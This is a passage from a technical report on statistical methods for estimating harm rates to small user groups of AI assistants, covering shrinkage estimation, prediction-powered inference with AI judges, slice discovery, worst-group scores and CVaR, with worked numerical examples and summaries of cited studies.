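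An evaluator can also test whether the group's harm rate differs from everyone else's without shrinking the estimate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, a 2025 paper, proposes choosing between two tests based on the amount of data. It uses an ordinary large-sample test if there are at least 30 good and 30 bad outcomes both inside and outside the group. At a harm rate of 10%, that takes about 300 cases from the group, so most small groups need the other test.

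The alternative is a Bayesian test. It combines a *prior*, which describes the rates considered plausible before seeing the data, with the observed counts to give a range of plausible differences between the group and everyone else. If the 95% range excludes zero, the test reports a disparity. The default prior is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the group's data, one harmful and one harmless.

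For 6 failures in 20, the range for the group's harm rate is about 15% to 52%. If the rate elsewhere is 10%, the test flags a disparity, even though the shrinkage estimate for the group was 14%. The two results are compatible, because the group's rate is probably above average but probably well below the observed 30%. An evaluator who runs this test on 50 groups still has to correct for multiple comparisons.

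The paper compared its test with a common rule that flags any gap of more than 10 points. The researchers trained classifiers on 20 random splits of each of two datasets, one of US criminal defendants and one of census incomes. For some small groups, the rule flagged unfairness on some splits but not on others, while the test consistently found too little evidence. For one large group, the test detected a smaller gap that the rule missed.

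The test needs more evidence when the bad outcome is more common. If 30% of all people get a bad outcome, a group of 10 needs at least six bad outcomes to count as disadvantaged. If 90% do, a group needs at least 35 members to count as disadvantaged, even if all of them get a bad outcome.

The default prior can cause false alarms when harms are rare. Suppose 0.1% of other users' conversations are harmful, and a group has 20 conversations with no harm. Because the prior adds an imaginary harmful case, the estimated range for the group's harm rate is 0.12% to 16%. The whole range is above 0.1%, so the test would indicate that the assistant harms this group more than others, even though none of the group's conversations was harmful. The method allows other priors, and for rare harms evaluators should use one based on the overall rate.

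### Predicting from what a group has in common with others

Shrinkage does less damage if it pulls a group's estimate toward a good prediction. Suppose the assistant does badly with older users and with speakers of a certain dialect, so the evaluator predicts a harm rate of 25% for older speakers of that dialect. The group's 6 failures in 20 cases would then give an estimate of about 26% instead of 14%.

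Herlihy and colleagues built their method on this idea. They used hospital records of people with diabetes and a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Dividing a sample of 5,000 patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 people. The sample included 620 women aged 80 or over, only six of whom were Hispanic.

The method fits a regression that predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, plus medical factors such as recent hospital visits. It also includes a separate term for each of the 32 groups, so it can reproduce the direct estimates exactly. A penalty discourages large terms. With no penalty, every group keeps its direct estimate, and with a very heavy one, all groups get the same value. The researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions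 on the rest.

Across 20 samples, the regression was much more accurate than direct estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler forms of shrinkage were about as accurate as the regression. Its main advantages over them were that it could use extra information about the groups and had an established way to calculate intervals.

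A penalty of this kind can still hide harm that affects only one combination of characteristics. If the assistant generally treats older people and speakers of the dialect well but fails older speakers of the dialect, only the term specific to that group can represent the failure, and the penalty pulls that term toward zero. When the researchers applied the method to the errors of five speech-recognition systems, shrinkage lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, who had the highest rate, and raised it for white women, who had the lowest.

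The speech data also show how treating repeated measurements as independent can create a finding. The dataset has 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When Herlihy and colleagues treated each recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate effects. That evidence disappeared when they averaged the recordings by speaker, though the separate effects remained. They concluded that the data could not settle whether the combined effect exists.

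*SureMap* (2024) extends shrinkage to several companies that use the same model and evaluate it on their own data. Each company's estimates can draw on results from the others, which could help when no company has many users from a group.

### Adding automatic scores

An AI judge can score every conversation in a group for very little money. Its average score alone isn't a safe estimate of the harm rate, because the judge makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the judge's scores for all the conversations with human labels for a few, using the labels to correct the judge:

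estimate = judge's average over all conversations + average of (human label − judge's score) over the labelled ones

Suppose a group has 10,000 conversations and the judge marks 12% of them as harmful. People label a random 100 and find harm in 10%, while the judge marks 9% of the same 100. The judge was one percentage point too low on the labelled cases, so the estimate is 12% + 1% = 13%. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 10%, but the sample seems to have contained a smaller share of harmful conversations than the whole group.

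If the judge is poor, this correction can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version with an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all − judge's average over the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 11.5%. The best λ is the covariance between the judge's scores and the human labels, divided by the variance of the scores. The estimate's variance is then the direct estimate's variance multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels.

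The table shows the standard error for a group with a 10% harm rate and 100 labels, assuming that the judge flags as many conversations as people would and that the group has far more than 100 conversations.

| Correlation between judge and people | Direct estimate | Original method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.4 | 3.0 points | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
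| 0 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |

High correlations are hard to achieve when harms are rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of the group's conversations are harmful, the tuned method reduces the standard error by about a third. If only 1% are harmful, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and the reduction is about 7%.

Very small samples cause another problem, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) found that tuning λ made confidence intervals too narrow when each comparison had only 20 to 40 labels. Fixing λ at 1 made the intervals more reliable. These tests used one language model's scores in place of human labels, so that the researchers knew the right answers.

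### When the judge's errors differ by group

A judge may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Prediction-powered inference can correct for this, but only with labels from the group itself. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless conversation, but misses 10% of harmful conversations among most users and 50% among speakers of a particular dialect. If the true harm rates are 10% for most users and 20% for the dialect speakers, the judge will flag 9% and 10% of their conversations. An evaluator who estimates the judge's error from the majority's labels would add one percentage point to both rates, giving 11% for the dialect speakers instead of 20%.

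Labels from the dialect speakers would show that the judge's estimate for them is ten points too low. But with only 20 such labels, that correction would have a standard error of almost seven points, so evaluators may be tempted to use the correction from the majority, which is more precise but badly wrong for dialect speakers.

Emmenegger and colleagues studied whether three chat models answered election questions differently when told the user's race or political party. They made 72 comparisons, each with 40 pairs of answers that people had rated for similarity. For each comparison, they used the other 71 to learn how the judge's scores typically relate to human ratings and adjusted the scores to match. They then used the comparison's own labels to correct the remaining error. This narrowed the confidence intervals, and the method stays valid in large samples even if the judge behaves differently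 in one comparison. They also proved that, once an evaluator tunes λ, rescaling or shifting the judge's scores cannot improve precision further; only a nonlinear adjustment can do so.

How often judges' errors differ by group is less clear. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of people from different demographic groups. Error rates were fairly even across groups on two of three datasets. On the third, the model disagreed with 38% of Black annotators' labels and 23% to 30% of labels from other ethnic groups. These figures measure how closely the model matched each group's opinions, not how well it recognises harm in each group's conversations.

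AI judges may be less reliable in some languages than in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies of AI judges and finds that several report only one reliability figure for all languages combined. Where results exist for separate languages, performance varies. In one safety test, for instance, judges classified Hindi examples less accurately than English ones.

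*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for correcting the judge's scores for many groups at once, including some that nobody has named. The method guarantees a limit on the remaining error, and the limit is lower for groups that the evaluator names. But the limit rises as a group gets smaller, and for a group with 1% of the cases it is roughly ten times as high as for the whole population. The method is for judges that choose the better of two answers, so the results may not carry over to judges that look for harm.

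### Two experiments with known answers

Kawano and colleagues combined tuned prediction-powered estimates with Fay–Herriot shrinkage. Automatic scores first reduce the noise in each group's estimate, and shrinkage then reduces it further. They tested this on two datasets in which every outcome was known. In each dataset, they revealed the outcomes for a random 10% of cases, estimated every group's average and compared the estimates with the true averages. They repeated this 100 times.

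One dataset held 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, and the goal was to estimate how accurately Microsoft's model phi-4 answered each type. The 10% budget allowed 932 labels, about 27 per type. The other dataset, PRISM, held 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. The researchers divided these by chatbot and type of conversation into 63 groups, each with about 0.6% to 2.6% of the responses. The budget there allowed 6,837 labels, about 108 per group.

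The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points of accuracy for the benchmark and in rating points for PRISM.

| Method | Benchmark | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 2.505 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 7.4 | 2.148 |
| The same, with shrinkage across all groups | 6.1 | 1.527 |
| The same, with extra shrinkage among related groups | 5.9 | 1.720 |

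For the benchmark, the extra information was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. For PRISM, the extra information was an AI judge's prediction of the user's rating, the response's length, whether the response answered the opening message, and whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives.

In one PRISM sample, for the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, the average 95% interval was 15 points wide for the direct estimate, 12 for the tuned estimate and 7 after shrinkage. These groups also had some of the least satisfied users, so precision improved where an evaluator would want it most.

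Shrinkage toward the overall average, on its own, reduced the benchmark error only from 8.19 to 8.04 points, presumably because phi-4's accuracy varied so much between question types that the formula put most of the weight on each type's own data. Most of the improvement came from information that predicted which groups would do badly.

The PRISM result may also be optimistic for an ordinary chat assistant. Users rated the responses they preferred 28 points higher on average than the others, so knowing which response they preferred helps a lot. Most assistants offer only one reply, so their developers don't have this information. When the AI judge was the only extra information, the best error was 1.943. Neither experiment measured harm, and each group's labels contain even less information when harms are rare.

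#### Choosing how much to smooth

The best method differed between the two datasets, and an evaluator with real data can't compare the estimates with the truth. Kawano and colleagues therefore developed a form of cross-validation for choosing a method. The evaluator divides the labelled cases into five parts, fits each candidate method on four of them and compares its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. Because the fifth part is itself noisy, the procedure subtracts an estimate of that noise.

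Across 100 PRISM samples, this procedure overestimated the error of its chosen method by about 7%. Ordinary cross-validation chose equally good methods but put their error at four times the true value, which could lead an evaluator to discard estimates that were accurate enough.

However, the PRISM score weights each group by its share of traffic. A method could therefore score well while badly underestimating harm to a group with 1% of users, just as an aggregate metric can hide that harm. An evaluator concerned about small groups should weight all groups equally, as the researchers did for the benchmark, and still check for outliers individually.

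### Why the labelled cases must come from a random draw

These methods assume a *probability sample*, in which every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Companies often instead ask people to review conversations that drew a complaint or an automatic flag. Suppose an assistant harms users in 10% of its conversations with each of two groups. If harmful conversations in the first group are twice as likely as harmless ones to reach a reviewer, about 18% of that group's reviewed conversations will be harmful. If harmed users in the second group complain more often, so that their conversations are four times as likely as harmless ones to reach a reviewer, that group's harm rate will appear to be about 31%.

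Reviewing more conversations chosen this way only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Kawano and colleagues showed this on PRISM by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be labelled. The bias remained as the number of labels grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference did not solve the problem, because it estimates the judge's errors from the same unrepresentative cases. The judge's scores for preferred and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while the users' own ratings differed by 28. The labelled cases therefore included too many responses that the judge had overrated, and the correction was too large.

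Evaluators can't remove the bias by weighting, as they could in a stratified sample, because they don't know how likely each conversation was to draw a complaint and can't estimate this from the labelled cases alone. They should therefore reserve part of the labelling budget for conversations drawn at random from each group. Kawano and colleagues suggest that flagged conversations can still add information when combined with such a sample.

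## Searching for harmed groups that nobody named in advance

All the methods so far start from a list of groups, so they can miss a harmed group that isn't on it. An evaluator can instead search the data for subsets, or slices, where errors cluster. Researchers call this *slice discovery*. It can find groups that nobody would have thought to name, but it also turns up many that have high error rates only by chance.

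### Why a fixed list misses groups

A list of attributes to check can include every relevant one and still miss a harm to people with a particular combination of them. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race (Black or white) and by sex, with race and sex independent of each other. A classifier accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, so it looks fair on each attribute, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

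Checking combinations works for this example, but the number of groups grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define 40 groups when taken singly, 760 in pairs and 9,120 in threes. An evaluator also can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because "everyone the system got wrong" is also a group, with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups with a simple definition, such as a combination of attributes. They also proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method is guaranteed to make even this search work on every dataset. Practical tools take shortcuts or limit how many attributes they combine.

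Sometimes the harmed group shares a feature that nobody recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. The dataset had no labels for drains, and about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. A radiologist found the problem by looking through the model's mistakes.

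For a chat assistant, the unrecorded feature could be a situation, such as asking about medicines on behalf of an elderly parent.

### Splitting the cases with a tree

When the test data do record attributes, a tree can search them one at a time. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method from psychology for finding test questions that are unfairly hard for some people. It works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by one attribute, such as age.
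2. Go through them in order, keeping a running total of each case's error minus the average error. If age makes no difference, the total stays near zero. If errors are concentrated at some ages, it drifts away.
3. Do the same for every attribute and choose the one with the strongest evidence of a difference, after a Bonferroni correction.
4. Split the cases where that total was farthest from zero, then repeat the process within each part until no difference is significant or too few cases remain.

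After the first i of n cases, the running total is:

W = [sum of (error − average error) over the first i cases] / (σ√n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For a single attribute, a total above 1.358 or below −1.358 is significant at the 5% level. Debelak calls this a *fluctuation test*. One test covers every possible age cut-off. A similar test on the spread of the errors distinguishes groups whose scores are consistently too low from groups whose scores are erratic.

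Because a tree splits on one attribute at a time, it could miss the Kearns example. Less extreme combinations are also hard to find. Suppose two unrelated attributes each apply to 10% of users, and the assistant harms 20% of the 1% who have both and 5% of everyone else. The harm rate is then 6.5% among users with the first attribute and 5% among users without it. An ordinary comparison would need about 23,000 random conversations to detect that difference with 80% power. It would need only about 5,600 to detect the harm to users with both attributes, if someone had thought to test that group.

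### Searching every combination of attributes

An exhaustive search avoids this problem. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, an early tool that could use either a tree or a search through combinations of attributes. SliceLine, which Svetlana Sagadeeva and Matthias Boehm published in 2021, made the second approach faster. According to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), SliceLine scores every group defined by one attribute, then every group defined by two, and so on up to a chosen depth, and returns the highest-scoring groups. It drops any group below a minimum size, along with all its subgroups, since they can't be any larger.

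The score rewards high error and penalises small size:

score = α × (group's error ÷ average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (total cases ÷ group's cases − 1)

SliceLine reports only groups with a score above zero. The table shows how many times the average error a group needs to qualify.

| Group's share of cases | α = 0.6 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1.09 |
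| 1% | 67 | 12 | 2 |

If the average harm rate is 5%, a group with 1% of cases needs a harm rate above 60% to qualify at α = 0.9, and it can never qualify at α = 0.6. Raising α to 0.99 makes it easier for the small group to qualify, but then a large group qualifies if its harm rate is only 1% above average, which often happens by chance.

### FairTree against SliceLine

Debelak compared the two methods on simulated essay scores from 1 to 4. In the main simulation, one of five yes-or-no attributes divided the essays into equal halves, and an automated scorer was biased against one half. Debelak created 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size and bias. The table gives the share of datasets in which each method reported a difference, with no bias and with a bias of 0.2 points.

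| Essays | FairTree, no bias | SliceLine, no bias | FairTree, bias of 0.2 | SliceLine, bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 94% | 11% | 95% |
| 200 | 3% | 76% | 43% | 78% |
| 500 | 3% | 26% | 94% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3% | 100% | 14% |

(FairTree used the fluctuation test, and SliceLine used α = 0.9.)

FairTree kept false alarms at or below the intended 5% and detected the bias much more reliably in the larger samples. A second version, which shuffles the data to see what differences chance can produce, detected the bias far less often. SliceLine with α = 0.6, which Debelak treats as the default, found nothing under any condition because its score penalizes small groups. A group containing half the essays would need an average error 1.67 times the overall average to qualify, and even the largest simulated bias produced only about 1.2 times. SliceLine's score ranks groups and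 is not a significance test, so the comparison partly measures how well two values of α suited these data.

Debelak also tested smaller groups in samples of 500 essays, with a bias of 0.25 points. FairTree detected the bias 91% of the time when the group had 100 essays but only 32% when it had 50. With a bias of 0.5 points, it correctly identified a group of 50 in 93% of datasets.

None of the simulated minorities made up less than 10% of cases, and the results would be much worse at 1%. For a group with share w, the running total peaks at about z × √(w(1 − w)), where z is the group's difference from everyone else in standard errors. The square root is 0.5 for a group with half the cases, 0.3 for a tenth and about 0.1 for a hundredth. A group with 1% of cases would therefore need a difference of almost 14 standard errors to reach the threshold of 1.358, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test.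 Unless the evaluator oversamples the group, that takes nearly 50 times as many cases as the ordinary test would need.

SliceLine also requires numerical data such as age to be sorted into bands, which can make a group's boundaries less precise. In a test on census data, Debelak added errors to the predictions for everyone under 25. With ages grouped by decade, FairTree put the boundary at 35, and SliceLine missed the added errors and reported men instead.

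### Clustering cases by their content

Chat logs often have no useful attributes to search, but an evaluator can group conversations by content. A language model turns each conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A clustering algorithm then groups conversations with similar embeddings. The evaluator compares harm rates between clusters, and a language model describes each cluster from a sample of its conversations.

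*AIA²* (2026) explains that clustering by content alone ignores how the system behaves, while clustering by the system's outputs alone groups unrelated cases together. Its method therefore combines the numbers representing content and outputs before clustering.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried simple clustering on the collapsed-lung X-rays. Only 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a person comparing the two could have spotted the pattern. On limb X-rays, the same method failed to isolate degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a general difficulty, which is that developers train image models to ignore irrelevant variation, so the embeddings may leave out the feature that marks the failing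 group. Embeddings of conversations could have a similar problem if they mostly capture the topic, since a frightened user and a curious one asking about the same drug might end up in the same cluster.

#### Recent tools for chat transcripts

Several recent tools have a language model describe each failure before clustering. *PARLEY* (2026) used GPT-4o to list the failures in 400 conversations, then grouped them into three categories with two subcategories each. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted 700 failure descriptions into 16 themes and banned vague words such as "communicate" from the theme names. *ProbeLLM* (2026) pairs failures at the edge of each cluster with similar cases that the system got right, which helps the language model describe what sets the failures apart. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to search real chatbot conversations for failures that no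 keyword would reveal, such as silently ignoring part of a request.

These tools show what went wrong, but an evaluator also needs to know who was harmed and how often. Calculating a harm rate requires counting all the conversations on each topic, not just the failures. If a tool finds 60 failures in 20,000 conversations about recipes and six in 30 conversations about debt, recipes have more failures, but the harm rate is 0.3% for recipes and 20% for debt.

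The counts can also be too small to interpret. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found failures in 45 of 194 conversations and reported that one type was concentrated in coding, where it made up five of the eight failures. With so few cases, the concentration could easily be due to chance.

*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, which clusters conversations of all kinds, not just failures. A language model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, and another writes a title and short summary for each cluster. To find harmed users, an evaluator could have a model extract each user's apparent situation, cluster the conversations by situation, and compare harm rates between clusters.

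### What a minimum size does to the smallest groups

Most of these tools discard small groups. Clio does this to protect privacy, removing clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove. *HiBug2* (2025), a tool for finding errors in image models, drops any combination of attributes with too few cases.

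The table shows how large a random sample must be for a small group to reach different minimum sizes on average.

| Minimum size | Sample needed for a 1% group | Sample needed for a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases (SliceLine in Debelak's simulations) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 cases (the Clio example) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 cases (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' clusters) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% of all cases | no sample is large enough | no sample is large enough |

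A high minimum group size can also weaken the results for larger groups. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) searched for groups with unusual outcomes at several minimum sizes. On bike-rental data, the best group's score fell from 2.18 to 0.76 when the minimum rose from 5% to 30% of cases.

Clustering can hide small groups even without an explicit minimum group size. ProbeLLM's algorithm treats isolated cases as noise, and PARLEY's fixed number of categories forces rare failures into the same categories as common ones. Someone should read the discarded cases where privacy rules allow, as with groups too small to report.

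### Why a group found by search looks worse than it is

A search picks out groups partly because they had bad luck in the sample. Suppose an assistant harms 5% of users in each of 1,000 separate groups, and the evaluator has 50 cases from each. There is a 96% chance that at least one group will have eight or more harmful cases, a measured rate of at least 16%. For a group chosen in advance, a result that bad would occur only 0.3% of the time. In a fresh sample, a group flagged by the search would average 2.5 harmful cases. When a search selects a group with a real problem, the measured rate also tends to be higher than the true rate.

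Clustering adds to this problem because, as Bi and colleagues point out, an algorithm will divide even a uniform population into clusters. Testing for differences between those clusters on the same data can then produce convincing results even when no real differences exist.

#### Confirming on the other half of the data

The simplest remedy is to search one half of the data for harmed groups and test those groups on the other half. All of a user's conversations should go in the same half, or the second half won't be independent of the first. The evaluator must also define each group by a rule that applies to new cases. For a cluster of conversations, this could be a written description that a judge applies without knowing which conversations were harmful.

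Splitting the data into one half for searching and one for testing makes harms to small groups harder to detect. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, a group with 1% of traffic has about 100, so about 50 remain for the test. If the harm rate elsewhere is 5%, the smallest rate the test can detect in that group rises from about 15% to about 21%. Bi and colleagues warn that a rare group may be missing from one half. If the system is already in use, the evaluator can search all the existing data and confirm the findings on new conversations.

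Another option in their review is to run the entire analysis on artificial data with no real groups, to see how large a difference the search produces by itself. For harm rates, an evaluator could shuffle the harm labels among users many times, repeating the search each time. If the worst group in the real data is no worse than the worst groups in the shuffled data, the search has not produced convincing evidence that this group is harmed more than others.

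#### Limits that hold for every group at once

The method in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses all the data both to find harmed groups and to measure the harm. It resamples the test cases with replacement many times. Each time, it calculates how far every group's result moves from the original and records the largest movement after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margin of error for all the groups. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that every group's true result falls within its margin, so the evaluator can pick out the worst group afterwards and still rely on its margin.

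Small groups get much wider margins. The method needs a threshold for group size, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% of the data in their examples. Below that threshold, halving a group's size makes the margin four times as wide, compared with 1.4 times for an ordinary confidence interval. In simulations with only 100 or 200 cases, limits meant to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87%.

For exploratory work, they recommend controlling the false discovery rate instead. They proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in large samples, even when groups overlap, if the outcome is yes-or-no and the comparison rate is known. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. Earlier work had found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. They traced the disparity among Black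 defendants to the younger ones, and their analysis flagged nearly every group under 25.

This procedure requires a fixed list of groups. If the possible groups are unlimited, Cherian and Candès also recommend splitting the data, using a tree to find candidate groups in one part, and testing those groups in the other.

### Whether people can use the groups that tools find

Developers often test tools that search for harmed groups by checking whether they rediscover known ones. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, measures how many of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group belong to the known one. But someone still has to work out what the cases in a discovered group have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that groups found in medical images may make little sense to clinicians.

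Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer-science students. Each student saw 12 sets of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, and described the kind of photograph that seemed to cause the failures. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced some of the sets, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than usual for that object.

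| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Sets that seemed to have a clear theme were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two tools overall. The tools select errors, so they can return the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right.

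Three students described each set, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the tools' sets. The researchers also dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching photographs, a problem that would be worse for very small groups. The study was small. It also used everyday photographs, so people who know a subject well might do better, and chat transcripts could be harder to interpret.

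Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people cases that contradict their description of a group. An evaluator who suspects that a chat assistant fails people asking on behalf of a parent should also read conversations in which it helped such people. If two people describe each group independently, the pattern is open to interpretation where their descriptions differ, and each description can be tested as a separate hypothesis on new data.

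## Measuring the worst-off group and the worst outcomes

After an evaluator has measured many groups, a developer will often want one number for how badly the system performs for the people it serves worst. The developer can use this number to choose which of two versions to release. Unlike an average, it doesn't fall just because the harmed group is small. But any calculation that selects extremes will reflect chance variation in the samples as well as real differences.

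### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

The *worst-group score* is the system's score on the group where it does worst. For harm, that means the highest harm rate among the groups. Suppose an assistant has a true harm rate of 10% in each of 20 groups, and the evaluator has 50 cases from each. The measured rates will scatter around 10%, with the highest averaging about 18.5% and the lowest about 3%. The evaluator would typically see a gap of more than 15 points between groups with the same true harm rate.

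The exaggeration grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of cases in each. The table shows the average worst-group score when every group's true harm rate is 10%.

| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 200 cases each | 500 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.1% | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 21.9% | 15.7% | 13.5% |

This can cause serious errors in release decisions. If a developer refuses to release any assistant whose measured harm rate exceeds 15% in any group, the assistant in the example would be rejected about 93% of the time. The developer could also improve the score by testing fewer groups, without changing the assistant.

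When group sizes differ, the smallest groups tend to have the worst measured results. If ten groups have 500 cases each and ten have 50 each, all with a true rate of 10%, one of the small groups will have the highest measured rate about 95% of the time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the measures that researchers and software tools use to summarise differences between groups, including the gap or ratio between the best- and worst-performing groups and the largest distance from the average. They found that all of these measures exaggerated the differences. A developer who believes an exaggerated figure may retrain the model under fairness constraints that make it less accurate for everyone.

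### Correcting the worst-group score

The simplest check is to estimate how high the worst group's harm rate would be by chance alone. An evaluator can simulate 20 groups of 50 cases with the same harm rate, record the highest measured rate, and repeat this thousands of times. In the example, the worst group would have at least 12 harmful cases (24%) about 6% of the time, and at least 13 (26%) about 2% of the time. A worst-group rate of 18% is therefore no evidence that any group is worse off than the others.

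To estimate the worst group's actual rate, the evaluator can use half of the data to choose the group and the other half to measure its rate, as with groups found by search. In the example, this gives the true rate of 10% on average. If the chosen group is not actually the worst, the estimate of the worst group's rate will be too low. Shrinking each group's rate before picking the highest also reduces the exaggeration, but it carries the risk for outliers described earlier.

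The worst-group score is most inflated when all groups have the same true harm rate. If instead one of the 20 groups has a true rate of 30% and the rest have 10%, the score averages about 30%, because the harmed group nearly always has the highest measured rate.

Lum and colleagues propose a different summary, the variance of the groups' true rates. The variance of the measured rates is too large by the average sampling variance, so the evaluator can subtract that amount, as in the shrinkage calculation. The usual method for computing a confidence interval, the *bootstrap*, recalculates the result on many new samples drawn with replacement from the data. This resampling adds its own noise, which requires a second correction.

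In the example, the groups' true rates are identical, but sampling noise produces a variance of about 0.0018, or a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Bootstrap resampling adds about the same noise again, which raises the variance to about 0.0036. Subtracting the noise once would leave a false spread of 4.2 points, so Lum and colleagues subtract it twice. On census income data, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences in a model's performance between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after the double correction.

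Variance, though, is a poor measure for finding harm to one small group, because it averages over all groups and a single group among many barely changes it. If one of 100 groups has a harm rate of 30% and the other 99 have 10%, the standard deviation of the true rates is only two percentage points. An evaluator looking for concentrated harm still needs the worst-group score, with a correction.

### Averaging the worst part of a distribution

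A worst-group score depends on someone having drawn the groups. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, avoids this by ranking people by their risk and averaging the worst fraction α. Banks use it to describe how much they could lose on their worst days. (They often name it after the part they leave out, so "CVaR95" is the average of the worst 5%.)

Suppose 95% of an assistant's users face a 1% risk of harm and the other 5% face a 30% risk. The average risk across all users is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or 2.45%. The worst-off 10% include that 5% and an equal number of users who face a 1% risk, so their average risk is 15.5%.

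There is also a formula that doesn't require sorting people:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all cutoffs η, of η + (1/α) × average of max(risk − η, 0)

For the worst 10%, the best cutoff is 1%. Only 5% of people exceed it, each by 29 percentage points, so the result is 1% + (0.05 × 29%) / 0.10, which is again 15.5%.

#### Why observed harms are not enough

In this example, each person's risk is known, but a log records only whether harm occurred. CVaR calculated from those yes-or-no outcomes looks informative but doesn't show how risk was distributed across users. If 10,000 users have one conversation each and 245 are harmed, the "worst" 5% are 500 conversations, 245 harmful and 255 harmless, so the CVaR is 49%. The CVaR would be the same if all 10,000 users had faced an equal risk of 2.45%.

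*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that for yes-or-no errors, CVaR is the smaller of 1 and the error rate divided by α. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) concludes that a classifier with the lowest possible error rate also has the lowest possible CVaR, so using CVaR to choose between classifiers has no benefit.

| Worst fraction α | CVaR of risk, when 5% of users face a 30% risk | CVaR of risk, when everyone faces 2.45% | CVaR of observed harms, in either case |
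|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.45% | 2.45% | 2.45% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2.45% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 2.45% | 24.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 2.45% | 49% |
| 1% | 30% | 2.45% | 100% |

The last column is the ceiling from the start of this report, which is the total harm divided by the group's share of traffic. It shows the worst the harm could be for a group of that size, but is not evidence of the actual harm.

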